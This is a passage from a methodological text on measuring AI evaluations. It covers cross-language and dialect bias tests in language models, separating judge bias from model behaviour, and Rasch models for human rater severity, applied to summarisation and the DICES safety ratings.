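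Dhar and colleagues conclude that the instability comes from particular items rather than whole languages, so retranslating or removing those items could fix it. They have strong evidence of large differences between items, but a DIF test can't detect a language-wide effect. The test also doesn't identify the cause of any shift, so it doesn't show that retranslation would help. Some flags on MGSM probably come from the errors that Peter and colleagues had already corrected, because the study used the original benchmark. All the models in the study had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and the language gaps that remained after the corrections were mostly in weaker models, so flag rates may be lower for the strongest models.

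### Treating the whole shift as a change in the model

The opposite assumption can be just as useful. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, gave each question a single difficulty in all languages, so that every shift counted as a change in the model's level. They wanted to know whether about 80 models could recall local culture better in the local language or in English. To remove general skill in each language, they also used questions that need no local knowledge:

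knowledge gap = (local − English, cultural questions) − (local − English, general questions).

The models were 0.48 logits better in Chinese on cultural questions and 0.44 logits worse on general ones, so the knowledge gap was 0.48 + 0.44 = 0.92 logits in favour of Chinese. Across the 13 languages, this gap averaged about 0.75 logits and favoured the local language in 98% of model-language combinations.

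Subtracting one gap from the other removes any effect that is the same for both sets of questions, but translation errors affect the two gaps in opposite directions. The general questions were translated from English into the local language, and the cultural questions from the local language into English. If translation makes a question t logits harder, it lowers the local score on the general questions and the English score on the cultural ones, which adds 2t to the knowledge gap. Thellmann and colleagues estimated that translation errors lowered accuracy by about 4.3 points overall. For a model at 75%, this is about 0.2 logits, which would explain 0.4 of the 0.75. The real effect is probably smaller, because native speakers removed the cultural questions with poor translations. It could be measured with a set of general questions written in the local language and translated into English.

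### Matched-guise tests

Sociolinguists have used the *matched-guise* technique since 1960. Listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' character, and researchers compare the judgments. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the technique to language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. Without mentioning race, they showed 12 models short texts in African American English or standard English, such as one that began "I be so happy" and its counterpart that began "I am so happy", and asked what the writer was like.

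The models linked African American English to words such as "lazy" and "dirty", matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs, and more often chose the death penalty for them in hypothetical murder trials. When the researchers asked the models directly about African Americans, the answers were much more positive. One version of the test compared texts with the same meaning. Another compared unrelated texts by different writers, which is more realistic because people who write in different dialects also tend to write about different things. The results were similar, but only the first version controls for topic.

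A matched-guise test measures the average shift across prompts, which a DIF test removes. It needs no anchors because the evaluator has built the two versions of each prompt as equivalent requests. Any difficulty the dialect adds is therefore part of how the model treats the dialect's speakers, even if it affects every prompt equally. The matched-guise test is thus better for determining whether a model treats dialect speakers worse, while DIF analysis is better for finding the prompts to inspect.

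The number of text pairs limits how far the result generalises, even if the evaluator collects many responses. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) collected 144,402 responses from 19 models, but for only 35 pairs of texts. It correctly averaged the responses for each text before comparing the pairs.

### Results on African American English

In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) used a language model to convert 4,183 exam and logic questions into African American English, following rules for 11 grammatical features. The table shows accuracy averaged over the seven models they tested.

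| Questions | Standard English | African American English | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social science | 70.5% | 59.4% | 11.0 points |
| Humanities | 65.7% | 55.4% | 10.3 points |
| Science and mathematics | 64.4% | 57.1% | 7.3 points |
| Logical reasoning | 47.0% | 43.2% | 3.8 points |

Faulty conversions probably explain only part of this. When the researchers converted the questions back, 93.7% kept their meaning. Even if a model that had been right 70% of the time failed all of the other 6.3%, it would lose only about 4.4 points. This check can miss errors, because a model may fix them while converting a question back.

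Another result points to the models as a source of the gap. With instructions that combined several strategies, such as recognising the dialect, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 71.8% to 78.8% in African American English and from 82.5% to 83.6% in standard English. Instructions can't restore information that a question has lost, so most of the questions behind the 7-point gain must still have been answerable. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024) used about 1,200 prompts that speakers of the dialect had rewritten, and still found an 11.5% drop for GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning. The drop was smaller but still significant for OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

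Models may also replace the dialect with standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) took 17,479 real tweets in African American English and translated them into standard English. The researchers gave six open-weight models the first part of a tweet and asked whether the dialect or the standard English continuation fitted better. When the first part was in African American English, Phi-4 chose the standard continuation 59.9% of the time, while Gemma-3 chose the dialect continuation 63.4% of the time.

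The same study shows why a matched-guise test needs a control for ordinary inconsistency. The researchers also translated the standard versions back into African American English, so each tweet had two dialect versions. They asked the models whether each version was positive, negative or neutral.

| | Same label for the tweet and its standard version | Same label for the two dialect versions (approximate) |
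|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 85% | 97% |
| Phi-4 | 81% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 49% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 47% | 53% |

The right-hand column is the ratio of two of the study's published rates, which cover slightly different sets of tweets. Gemma-3 and Phi-4 rarely changed their labels between two versions in the same dialect but did so more often across dialects, which is good evidence of a dialect effect. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-70B changed their labels almost as often within the dialect as across dialects, so most of their disagreement reflects sensitivity to any rewording. An evaluator can measure this sensitivity in any dialect study by adding a paraphrase of each prompt in standard English.

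### Separating the model's behaviour from the evaluator's

Unlike exam questions, safety prompts have no answer key, so a judge must decide whether each reply is safe. A judge who reads the prompt also sees its dialect, which could influence the rating. To measure this influence, the evaluator can show the judge a different version of the prompt from the one the model answered.

Suppose a judge rates 80% of the replies to standard prompts as safe, but only 64% of the replies to dialect prompts. The evaluator then pairs the unchanged replies to the dialect prompts with the standard prompts, and the judge rates 74% of them as safe.

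| Replies to | Judge sees standard prompt | Judge sees dialect prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompts | 80% | Not yet measured |
| Dialect prompts | 74% | 64% |

In the bottom row the replies are identical, so the 10-point difference (74 − 64) comes from the judge. In the left-hand column the judge is always given a standard prompt, so the 6-point difference (80 − 74) comes from the model's behaviour. Together they make up the 16-point gap. In logits, the judge's part is 0.47 and the model's is 0.34. Retraining the model could remove at most 6 of the 16 points.

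This split depends on which three cells the evaluator fills. Suppose the judge rates 76% of the replies to standard prompts safe when they appear next to dialect prompts. The judge's part is then 80 − 76 = 4 points for these replies and 10 points for replies to dialect prompts. The model's part is 6 points when the replies appear next to standard prompts and 12 when they appear next to dialect prompts. No single split is correct here, but the evaluator can report the averages, 9 points for the model and 7 for the judge, and add that the dialect made the judge stricter mainly towards replies to dialect prompts. If the 76% were 70%, both calculations would give 6 points for the model and 10 for the judge.

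The two parts also differ in precision. With 500 prompts, the 6 points have a 95% margin of error of about ±5 points if the evaluator treats the two sets of replies as independent. The 10 points come from judging the same replies twice, so only changed verdicts affect the estimate. If 65 verdicts changed to safe and 15 to unsafe, the margin is about ±3.4 points.

Changing the prompt doesn't help if the reply is in dialect, because the judge still sees the dialect. The 6 points would then partly reflect the judge's reaction to it. Researchers who compare languages deal with this by translating the replies. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), GPT-4o, given the same instructions, labelled more of the replies to Igbo and Swahili requests harmful after the replies were translated into English. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), translating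 the replies barely changed the measured downside of safety training on average, although individual judgments before and after translation correlated at only about 0.8.

The 10 points attributed to the evaluator also come from a single judge, and another judge may give a different figure. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) found that writing the judge's instructions in the language of the text raised some judges' scores and lowered others', and that averaging over judges hid this.

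### Checking the meaning with speakers

The calculation assumes that the standard and dialect prompts ask for the same thing. If they don't, the judge scores the model's reply as an answer to a different question. Even a few mismatched pairs can distort the result. Suppose 6 of every 100 dialect prompts had lost a word that made the request clearly harmless, and this changed the model's replies from safe to unsafe. The 6-point difference would then be due to the missing words rather than the dialect.

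Speakers of the dialect should preferably write the prompts. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models tended to use too few of the dialect's grammatical features. Models may also refuse to rewrite harmful requests. When Kim and colleagues built their dialect prompts for image generators, the translating model's refusals removed the most prompts from the most graphic categories, which a safety test most needs. If a model must rewrite the prompts, it should not be one of the models under test, and all the models under test should get the same rewrites. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), two GPT models each judged complaints from a different set of rewrites, so differences between their judgments could come from either the models or the rewrites.

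Other speakers can then check the pairs in the following steps:

1. Some speakers see only the dialect prompt. They write down in standard English what the user wants and rate how dangerous the request is. Others do the same for the standard prompt. This shows whether a reader would understand the same request without having seen the other version.
2. A third group sees both versions and answers separate questions about whether they ask for the same thing, whether they are equally clear about the user's purpose, and whether someone would really write the dialect version.
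3. The evaluator mixes in some pairs with deliberate errors, such as a missing "not", to measure how many errors the speakers catch.
4. The evaluator removes the pairs that fail, before looking at any safety scores, and makes the same comparison with the rest.

Three native speakers directly checked 2,000 of the tweet pairs for equivalent meaning, and all three gave the same answer for 91.3% of them. Because the speakers could also have agreed that a pair differed, an evaluator should also report the share of pairs judged equivalent. None of the three came from the South, and the study's researchers say southern speakers should be included next. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), two native speakers checked Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin versions of 260 sentences. The researchers caution that, because a language model wrote the sentences, the dialect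 features still reflect what the model has learned about these varieties.

For a large benchmark, checking a random sample of pairs is enough. If speakers find no bad pairs among 100, the true rate is probably below 3%. Bad pairs could then account for at most about 3 of the 6 points of behaviour, provided that the speakers also caught the deliberate errors. If they found none among 300, that limit would fall to 1 point.

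## Estimating how severe each human rater is

Changing the prompt that a judge sees can show whether a dialect affects that judge's ratings. But raters also differ in how strict they are overall, and a system can score badly because stricter raters happened to rate its replies. The many-facet Rasch model estimates each rater's severity from the same ratings that measure the replies, and adjusts the replies' scores for it.

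### The many-facet model

The model describes each step up the rating scale. If Pₖ is the chance that a rater gives a reply the rating k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the chance of the rating just below it, then

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = quality − item difficulty − rater severity − thresholdₖ.

- *Quality* is the reply's level on the construct, such as its safety or accuracy. Some analysts estimate it for each reply, and others estimate one value for each system.
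- *Item difficulty* belongs to a question on the rating form. If raters give high marks for clarity more readily than for accuracy, accuracy is the more difficult item.
- *Rater severity* is how far a rater leans towards the lower categories. The model assumes that it is the same for everything the rater scores.
- The *threshold* is how hard it is to reach category k from the category below, compared with the other steps on the scale.

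With only two categories there is a single step, and the model becomes the pass-fail version from the earlier examples.

Suppose a four-point scale has thresholds of −2, 0 and 2, a reply has quality 1, and the question has difficulty 0.5. For a rater of severity 0, the log-odds of the three steps are 2.5, 0.5 and −1.5. If the lowest category has a weight of 1, the second has e^2.5 = 12.2, the third has e^(2.5 + 0.5) = 20.1, and the fourth has e^(2.5 + 0.5 − 1.5) = 4.5. Dividing each weight by the sum of all four gives the probability of that category.

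| | Rating 1 | Rating 2 | Rating 3 | Rating 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater with severity 0 | 3% | 32% | 53% | 12% | 2.74 |
| Rater with severity 1 | 12% | 53% | 32% | 3% | 2.26 |

One logit of severity costs this reply about half a point.

Many projects train raters until they agree and then treat them as interchangeable. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* describes an approach that instead treats each rater as an independent expert with a personal standard, not a "scoring machine". Raters may differ in strictness as long as each is consistent.

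### Fitting the model

The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a guide for language examiners, illustrates the steps with a German writing exam. Eighteen raters marked essays on three questions, using four levels numbered 2 to 5.

The ratings alone don't determine where zero falls on the scale, so the analyst must first fix it. The usual choice is to set the average severity and the average item difficulty to zero, make the thresholds sum to zero, and leave the qualities unconstrained. A rater with a severity of 0.8 is then 0.8 logits stricter than the average rater in this project.

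After checking the linkage between raters, the analyst runs the estimation. The program starts with a guess and calculates each rater's expected total for the replies they scored. If a rater's real total is lower, the program raises its severity estimate for that rater. It adjusts its estimates for the replies and questions in the same way, and repeats the process until the expected totals match the real ones. It uses only the existing ratings, so missing ratings don't have to be filled in.

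Raw averages can't replace this step. In the German exam, Raters 10 and 14 gave almost the same average mark, 3.48 and 3.45, but their severities were −1.02 and 1.83 logits. Rater 14 had received better essays. On essays of average quality, the model predicts averages of 3.94 for Rater 10 and 3.15 for Rater 14.

Each severity estimate has a standard error, which depends mainly on how many ratings the rater gave. Rater 7 gave 204 ratings and had a severity of −2.24 with a standard error of 0.15. Rater 16 gave 60 and had a severity of 2.40 with a standard error of 0.30. The Wald test that compares item difficulties can also compare two raters. For Raters 14 and 15, with severities of 1.83 and 1.21, the test statistic is 2.18, so the difference is statistically significant. Programs also report a *separation reliability*, the share of the variation in severity that isn't estimation error. It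 was 0.98 in the German exam, which means that the raters reliably differed in severity, not that they agreed.

#### Checking each rater's consistency

The analyst then compares each rating with the model's expected rating. In the four-point example, the rater with severity 0 has an expected rating of 2.74 and a standard deviation of 0.69. A rating of 3 is therefore 0.4 standard deviations above the expected rating, and a rating of 1 is 2.5 standard deviations below it.

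*Outfit* is the average of these standardised differences squared. *Infit* is the sum of the squared differences in rating points, divided by the sum of the model's predicted variances. Both are about 1 for a rater who varies as much as the model predicts, but outfit is much more sensitive to a single unexpected rating.

For example, suppose that a rater's squared difference from the expected rating equals the variance, 0.5, on each of 19 replies. Nearly everyone would give the twentieth reply the top mark, so its variance is only 0.05, but the rater marks it one point below expectation. The squared standardised difference for that reply is 1 / 0.05 = 20. Outfit is (19 + 20) / 20 = 1.95, while infit is (9.5 + 1) / (9.5 + 0.05) = 1.10. An analyst who sees high outfit with infit near 1 should look for one odd rating before concluding that the rater is careless.

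Analysts commonly accept infit and outfit mean-square values from 0.5 to 1.5, and some use 0.7 to 1.3 when much depends on the result. Higher values suggest that the rater is inconsistent. Lower values mean that the ratings are too predictable, perhaps because the rater avoids the ends of the scale, answers every question from one overall impression (a *halo effect*) or copies a colleague. Neither statistic detects severity, since a consistently harsh rater fits the model well.

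#### Checking the scale

The thresholds should normally rise from each category to the next. In the German exam they were −3.60, −0.10 and 3.70, so each category was the most likely rating for some range of essays. When a threshold is lower than the one before it, the category between them is never the most likely rating.

Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002), in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, found reversed thresholds on a Florida mathematics test. One question was scored 0, 1 or 2, and its thresholds were 0.96 and −0.96 relative to its difficulty. Two raters scored each of the 557 answers, and they agreed on a score of 1 for only 42 answers and on a score of 2 for 78. The model allows reversed thresholds, but they are a reason to check whether raters understand the middle category.

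#### Computing adjusted scores

Finally, the analyst calculates each reply's *fair average*, the rating it would get from a rater of average severity on a question of average difficulty. One candidate in the German exam was rated by the two strictest raters and averaged 4.33, which rounds to level 4. The candidate's fair average was 4.84, which rounds to level 5. Using fair averages would have changed the level of 53 candidates, about one in six, and lowered it for 41 of them.

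These corrections are uncertain for individual cases. The candidate's estimated proficiency was 5.38 logits, with a large standard error of 0.81 because there were only six ratings. An AI evaluator should therefore be cautious about the adjusted score of a single reply, but can average over many replies to compare systems. The correction also assumes that a rater is equally severe with everyone, and it is less reliable if that is false.

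### Severity and centrality

A severe rater gives lower marks to everything. A rater with *centrality* overuses the middle categories, which raises the marks of bad replies and lowers those of good ones. On a seven-point scale, such a rater might give a 3 to a terrible reply and a 5 to an excellent one. The rater's average severity could be zero, but the difference between good and bad systems would look smaller than it is.

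To measure centrality, the analyst gives each rater a separate set of thresholds. The effect is easiest to see on a three-point scale, for a reply whose quality equals the item difficulty plus the rater's severity.

| Rater's two thresholds | Chance of the middle category | Standard deviation of the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| −2 and 2 | 79% | 2 |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 45% | 0.5 |
| 2 and −2 | 6% | 2 |

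Widely spaced, rising thresholds therefore indicate centrality. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) first write that raters who avoid the ends of the scale have closely spaced thresholds, but then give a conflicting rule, that a large standard deviation of the thresholds indicates centrality. The second rule is right when the thresholds rise. But the standard deviation ignores their order, so it can't distinguish the rater in the top row, who nearly always picks the middle, from the one in the bottom row, who hardly ever does. An analyst who uses the standard deviation should also check the order of the thresholds and look at a chart of the rater's marks.

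Estimating separate thresholds for each rater also requires more data. The Council of Europe guide repeats the recommendation of ten observations per category, which now applies to each rater. If a rater has used a category only once or twice, the thresholds on either side of it may be far apart by chance.

### OpenAI's summarization ratings

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied this model to ratings that OpenAI had collected for a 2020 study of learning from human feedback. Fifteen trained raters gave 6,312 ratings to news article summaries from 19 sources. Most sources were language models, and the others included human writers and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article. The raters scored coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality from 1 to 7.

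Raters agreed only modestly on the 371 summaries that at least two people had rated. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. These values are low partly because raters gave so many 7s, and kappa tends to be low when most ratings fall in one category.

The study gives good evidence that the raters differed in severity. Raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient across systems, and Raters 4, 10 and 12 were mostly severe. The three severe raters also stood out in the raw data because they didn't share the other raters' strong preference for the top mark.

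More strikingly, adjusting for raters changed the ranking of the systems. By average rating, the best language model was T5, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on news summaries. A 6.7-billion-parameter model with similar training came second, and another 6.7-billion-parameter model, trained with human feedback, came third. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked highest, above T5 and even the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw averages might lead developers to choose the wrong system.

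#### Do the adjusted scores share a scale?

The new ranking is doubtful because Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model for each of the 19 systems. Each model's scale has its own zero point, and the paper doesn't report how they set it. If they set the average severity to zero in every model, the scores are comparable across systems only when the same raters scored every system and were equally strict with all of them.

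Suppose systems A and B both have quality 1. Raters with severities of −1 and 0 score A, and raters with severities of 0 and 1 score B.

| | True severities | Severities in the separate fit | True quality | Quality in the separate fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | −1 and 0 | −0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| System B | 0 and 1 | −0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The separate fits reproduce all the ratings perfectly, but they put A one logit ahead. The adjustment corrects for differences between raters within each system, but not for the difference between the two panels. If the analyst instead set the average quality to zero in every fit, all the systems would come out equal regardless of the ratings.

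In OpenAI's data, the systems probably had similar panels of raters, because most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they evaluated. That makes the change in ranking harder to explain. A strict rater who scores every system lowers all their averages, so the raw ranking should already be roughly fair. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the low raw rank of the larger human-feedback model to strict and central ratings, especially from Rater 10. But if Rater 10 also scored the other systems' summaries of the same articles, those systems had the same disadvantage.

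The separate thresholds are another possible explanation. On a scale from 0 to 2, an average rating of 1.5 corresponds to a quality of 1.0 logits if the thresholds are −0.5 and 0.5, but 2.1 logits if they are −2 and 2. Two systems with identical ratings could therefore get different adjusted scores if the program estimated wider thresholds for one of them. This correction would be proper if the raters had actually used the middle of the scale more for that system, but the thresholds are probably imprecise. With 15 raters, 19 systems and six thresholds for each combination, there are up to 1,710 to estimate. Even if each of the 6,312 ratings includes scores on all four questions, each combination has on average only about 89 scores, spread over seven categories.

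Rater severity doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. When Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a model with no rater terms, again separately for each system, the larger human-feedback model still moved from third place to second among the language models.

They tried adding the system as a facet but couldn't estimate the model, probably because each summary belongs to only one system. Separate severity terms for a rater and the rater's group cause the same problem, and the same solution works here. The analyst can leave the system out, fit one model to all the summaries with one severity and one set of thresholds per rater, and then average the qualities of each system's summaries. The overlap between raters would keep the estimates on a common scale, and anyone could check the ranking against the articles for which one rater had scored all 19 summaries.

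Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept. They show that the rater-severity model can find raters who need attention, but the evidence for ranking human-feedback models first is weak until someone fits the systems jointly.

### The DICES safety ratings

Summaries have a fairly clear standard of quality, but people may sincerely disagree about what is safe. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected ratings to study this disagreement. People tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, and a diverse group of raters then judged the chatbot's last reply in each conversation.

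The smaller of the dataset's two parts has 350 conversations, each scored by all 123 raters, who lived in the United States. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity. They later excluded 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 raters were 57 women and 47 men. Of the 104, 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial.

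The raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations. They could answer "No" (safe), "Unsure" or "Yes" (unsafe). The dataset also contains an overall rating, which Aroyo and colleagues calculated from the answers. A single "Yes" is enough for the conversation to be rated unsafe.

Every rater rated every conversation, so linkage is perfect, and each rater's average shows how readily that rater flags harm. But these averages can't show whether the whole panel is too lenient. In 30% of conversations, a safety expert chose "unsafe" and most raters chose "safe". The opposite happened in 4%. A many-facet model fitted only to the ordinary raters' scores would set their average severity to zero, so it would not reveal this gap.

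#### Five raters and 100 conversations

Niu, Bradley and colleagues used part of this dataset to demonstrate the many-facet model in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments* (2025). They randomly chose five of the 123 raters and 100 of the 350 conversations. They then analysed the overall rating and the rating for each of the five kinds of harm.

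Severities ranged from −0.83 logits for Rater 4 to 1.66 for Rater 5. The scale ran from 0 for "No" to 2 for "Yes", so the most severe rater, Rater 5, found the least harm. The difference of 2.49 logits means Rater 4 had about 12 times Rater 5's odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring answers. Pairs of raters gave the same answer only 28% to 63% of the time. Yet every rater had an infit between 0.89 and 1.16, which Niu and colleagues interpret as raters consistently applying different standards.

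That interpretation may be too generous to Rater 5, who answered "No" almost every time. Niu and colleagues describe drawing their sample from all 123 raters and don't mention removing the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had excluded. If those 19 were left in, there was a 57% chance that the sample would include at least one of them. Good fit statistics can't rule out that Rater 5 clicked "No" without reading, because a rater who did that would be very predictable. The time Rater 5 spent on each conversation, which the dataset records, would be better evidence.

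#### One severity for six questions

Giving each rater a single severity score makes sense only if the six ratings measure one thing, and they don't. Niu and colleagues compared the ratings with random data and found three factors, and a one-factor model fit poorly. Agreement between raters also varied greatly by question, with an intraclass correlation (where 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.62 for political affiliation and 0.03 for policy violations.

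Suppose one rater is a logit more severe than average on political content and a logit more lenient on hateful content, and another rater is the reverse. Both have an average severity of zero, so correcting for average severity would change nothing, even though the two disagree on nearly every difficult conversation. Even the essay raters in the German exam varied in this way. In 18.5% of rater-question combinations, severity differed significantly from the rater's usual level, compared with about 5% expected by chance. An evaluator using DICES should therefore estimate each rater's severity separately for each kind of harm.

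The overall rating is fully determined by other answers already in the data, so including it counts the same judgments twice. This makes the ratings look more predictable than independent answers would be and makes the standard errors too small.

"Unsure" was never the most likely answer at any level of harm, so Niu and colleagues suggest merging categories or defining "Unsure" more clearly. Defining it more clearly seems safer. A rater who doesn't know whether a claim is false may choose "Unsure" for harmless and very dangerous misinformation alike, in which case the answer doesn't belong between "No" and "Yes".

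Other details of the analysis are unreliable. Niu and colleagues report "at least ten" distinct levels of severity, which is impossible with five raters. The number comes from an index that compares the spread of severities with their standard errors, and this index can exceed the number of raters. They also describe overlapping scores on a nine-point scale, although the ratings have three categories.

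This analysis can't show whether demographic groups judge safety differently, because five raters are too few to distinguish differences between groups from differences between individuals. The full set of 104 raters would be much better suited to that question.

Whether to adjust for severity also depends on what the score is for. Correcting every rating to an average severity treats the differences between raters as error. Aroyo and colleagues deliberately call them diversity, and argue that they may be crucial to how well a system works in practice. An evaluator comparing two chatbots can remove the differences, but one estimating how many people would find a reply harmful should keep them.

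### Repeated ratings of the same reply

Collecting more than 100 ratings per conversation also raises a statistical problem. A model that estimates one quality for each system treats all the ratings of that system's replies as independent after accounting for quality, difficulty and severity. But ratings of the same reply are all affected by whatever was unusual about that reply. If a normally safe chatbot gives one dangerous answer and ten raters mark it down, the model counts their ratings as ten separate pieces of evidence about the chatbot.

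Patz and colleagues show the consequence with a simpler model for averages. If an examinee gives J answers and R raters score each one, the error variance of the examinee's average is

(variance between answers) / J + (variance between ratings) / (J × R).

More raters shrink only the second part. The table assumes that a chatbot gives ten replies and that both variances are 1.

| Raters per reply | Correct standard error | Standard error if all ratings were independent |
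|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

With 100 raters, the usual model would be extremely confident about a chatbot from which it has seen only ten replies.

The objection is weaker when each reply has its own quality, as in the summarization study, because additional ratings add information about that reply. But the margin of error for a system must still depend on how many replies it gave. The four scores that one rater gives to a summary may also reflect a single overall impression, although Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish checked for this dependence and found little.

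#### The hierarchical rater model

Patz and colleagues solve the problem by splitting the process into two stages. In the first, the examinee's level and the question's difficulty determine an *ideal rating* for each answer, the score that a perfectly accurate rater would give. In the second, each rater tries to report the ideal rating and may miss it. The chance that a rater gives category k is proportional to

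exp(−(k − ideal rating − bias)² / (2 × variability²)).

*Bias* is how far above or below the ideal rating the rater's marks usually fall. It has the opposite sign to severity, so strict raters have negative values. *Variability* is how much the rater's marks scatter. On one part of the Florida test, Rater 13 had a bias of −0.07 and a variability of 0.43, and Rater 16 had −0.25 and 0.72. For an answer with an ideal rating of 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, the formula gives Rater 13 an 87% chance of choosing 3 and Rater 16 only a 52% chance. The ordinary many-facet model has no separate term for variability, though infit may reveal it.

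The Florida data show that extra raters can add little precision. Patz and colleagues give detailed results for five of the 557 students, and the table shows the average width of the 95% intervals for those students' proficiency, in logits.

| Questions | Ratings per answer | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.47 |
| 11 | 2 | 1.71 |
| 11 | 6 | 1.69 |

Adding eight questions narrowed the intervals by about a third, but tripling the number of ratings per answer made almost no difference. An AI evaluator comparing systems therefore has good reason to collect more answers, rather than more ratings of each, once the raters share enough ratings to estimate severity.

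The hierarchical model also fitted the Florida ratings much better than the many-facet model. It scored 35,198 against 55,667 on a measure that penalises additional parameters, where lower is better. Some of this improvement may come from letting raters differ in consistency rather than from handling repeated ratings correctly. Patz and colleagues also tested both models on simulated data, where the many-facet model's intervals were too narrow. However, they generated those data from the hierarchical model, so the test shows what goes wrong when ratings are dependent but not how often that happens.

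The hierarchical model is harder to fit and can be less informative about the best raters. For example, two of the Florida raters almost always gave the ideal rating, and their bias could have been anywhere from about −0.45 to 0.44. When an evaluator only needs accurate margins of error for whole systems, it is simpler to fit the ordinary model many times, each time to a random sample of replies, keeping all the ratings of each reply together.

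In practice, the model estimates the ideal rating as a consensus from the raters' own marks. This is reasonable for a mathematics answer with a scoring guide. But a DICES conversation that half the raters sincerely consider harmful may have no single ideal rating, and the model would treat the disagreement as rater bias or unreliability.

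## Testing whether severity depends on a group

The many-facet model assumes that each rater is equally severe with everything they rate. This is false if, for example, raters flag insults to their own religion more readily than insults to other religions. Such changes in severity are called *differential rater functioning* (DRF), the counterpart of DIF for raters. *autopsych*, a program for Rasch analysis, tests for both DIF and DRF by adding the same kind of term to the Rasch model.

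A severe rater flags less when high ratings mean harm, so *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) reverses the sign of severity and calls the result *sensitivity*, which is higher for raters who flag more.

### Three ways in which groups can differ

Suppose two groups of raters, A and B, judge the same four replies. The table shows the share of each group that flags each reply as harmful, for three possible versions of group B.

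| Reply | Group A | B is more sensitive to everything | B is more sensitive on religion only | B orders the replies differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion 1 | 27% | 50% | 50% | 73% |
| Religion 2 | 73% | 88% | 88% | 27% |
| Politics 1 | 50% | 73% | 50% | 88% |
| Politics 2 | 88% | 95% | 88% | 50% |
| Average | 60% | 77% | 69% | 60% |

In the first version, group B's log-odds of a flag are one logit higher on every reply, so subtracting one logit makes the groups agree. In the second, group B's log-odds are one logit higher on religion, but the groups don't differ on politics. Subtracting the average difference of 0.5 logits would leave group B 0.5 too high on religion and 0.5 too low on politics. In the third, the groups disagree about which reply in each pair is worse, but their averages are equal, so comparing only averages would miss the largest disagreement of the three versions.

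Each pattern needs its own term in the model.

| Pattern | Log-odds of a flag | Test |
|---|---|---|
| More sensitive to everything | harmfulness − severity, where each group has its own average severity | Compare the average severities |
| More sensitive to some content | harmfulness − severity + interaction of rater group and content | A t-test for each interaction, and a chi-square test for all of them together |
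| A different order | harmfulness as this group sees it − severity | Correlate the two groups' estimates of harmfulness |

In the first test, the sample size is the number of raters, not the number of ratings. Suppose severities have a standard deviation of 0.9 logits within each group and the group averages differ by 0.4 logits. With 50 raters per group, the standard error of the difference is 0.9 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.18, so the difference is 2.2 standard errors. With five raters per group, the standard error is 0.57, and the difference could easily be due to chance even if every rater had scored a thousand replies.

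The second test can only detect a difference between differences. In the example, the gap between the groups is one logit larger on religion than on politics. Group B may be unusually sensitive about religion, or it may be one logit more sensitive in general and unusually tolerant about politics. Both explanations fit the ratings equally well. If the analyst makes the interaction terms sum to zero, they will be 0.25 for group B on religion, −0.25 for group B on politics, and the reverse for group A. An interaction of 0.25 logits in this two-by-two table therefore corresponds to a one-logit difference between the gaps.

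For the third test, the analyst has to correct for noise, which lowers any correlation. If the two groups' estimates correlate at 0.60 and have reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.75, the corrected correlation is 0.60 / √(0.80 × 0.75) = 0.77. The analyst should also calculate the corrected correlation within each kind of content, because the second pattern lowers the overall correlation too. In a milder form of the third pattern, a group orders the replies in the same way but reacts less to the differences between them. A model can represent this with a slope that multiplies harmfulness and differs by group.

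Randomly reassigning the group labels, as in DIF tests on families of models, is a useful check for all three patterns, as long as the analyst keeps each rater's ratings together.

### Separate fits or one joint model

An analyst can look for the second pattern by splitting the ratings by content, fitting a model to each part and comparing each rater's two severities. Alternatively, the analyst can fit one model to all the ratings and add the interaction terms.

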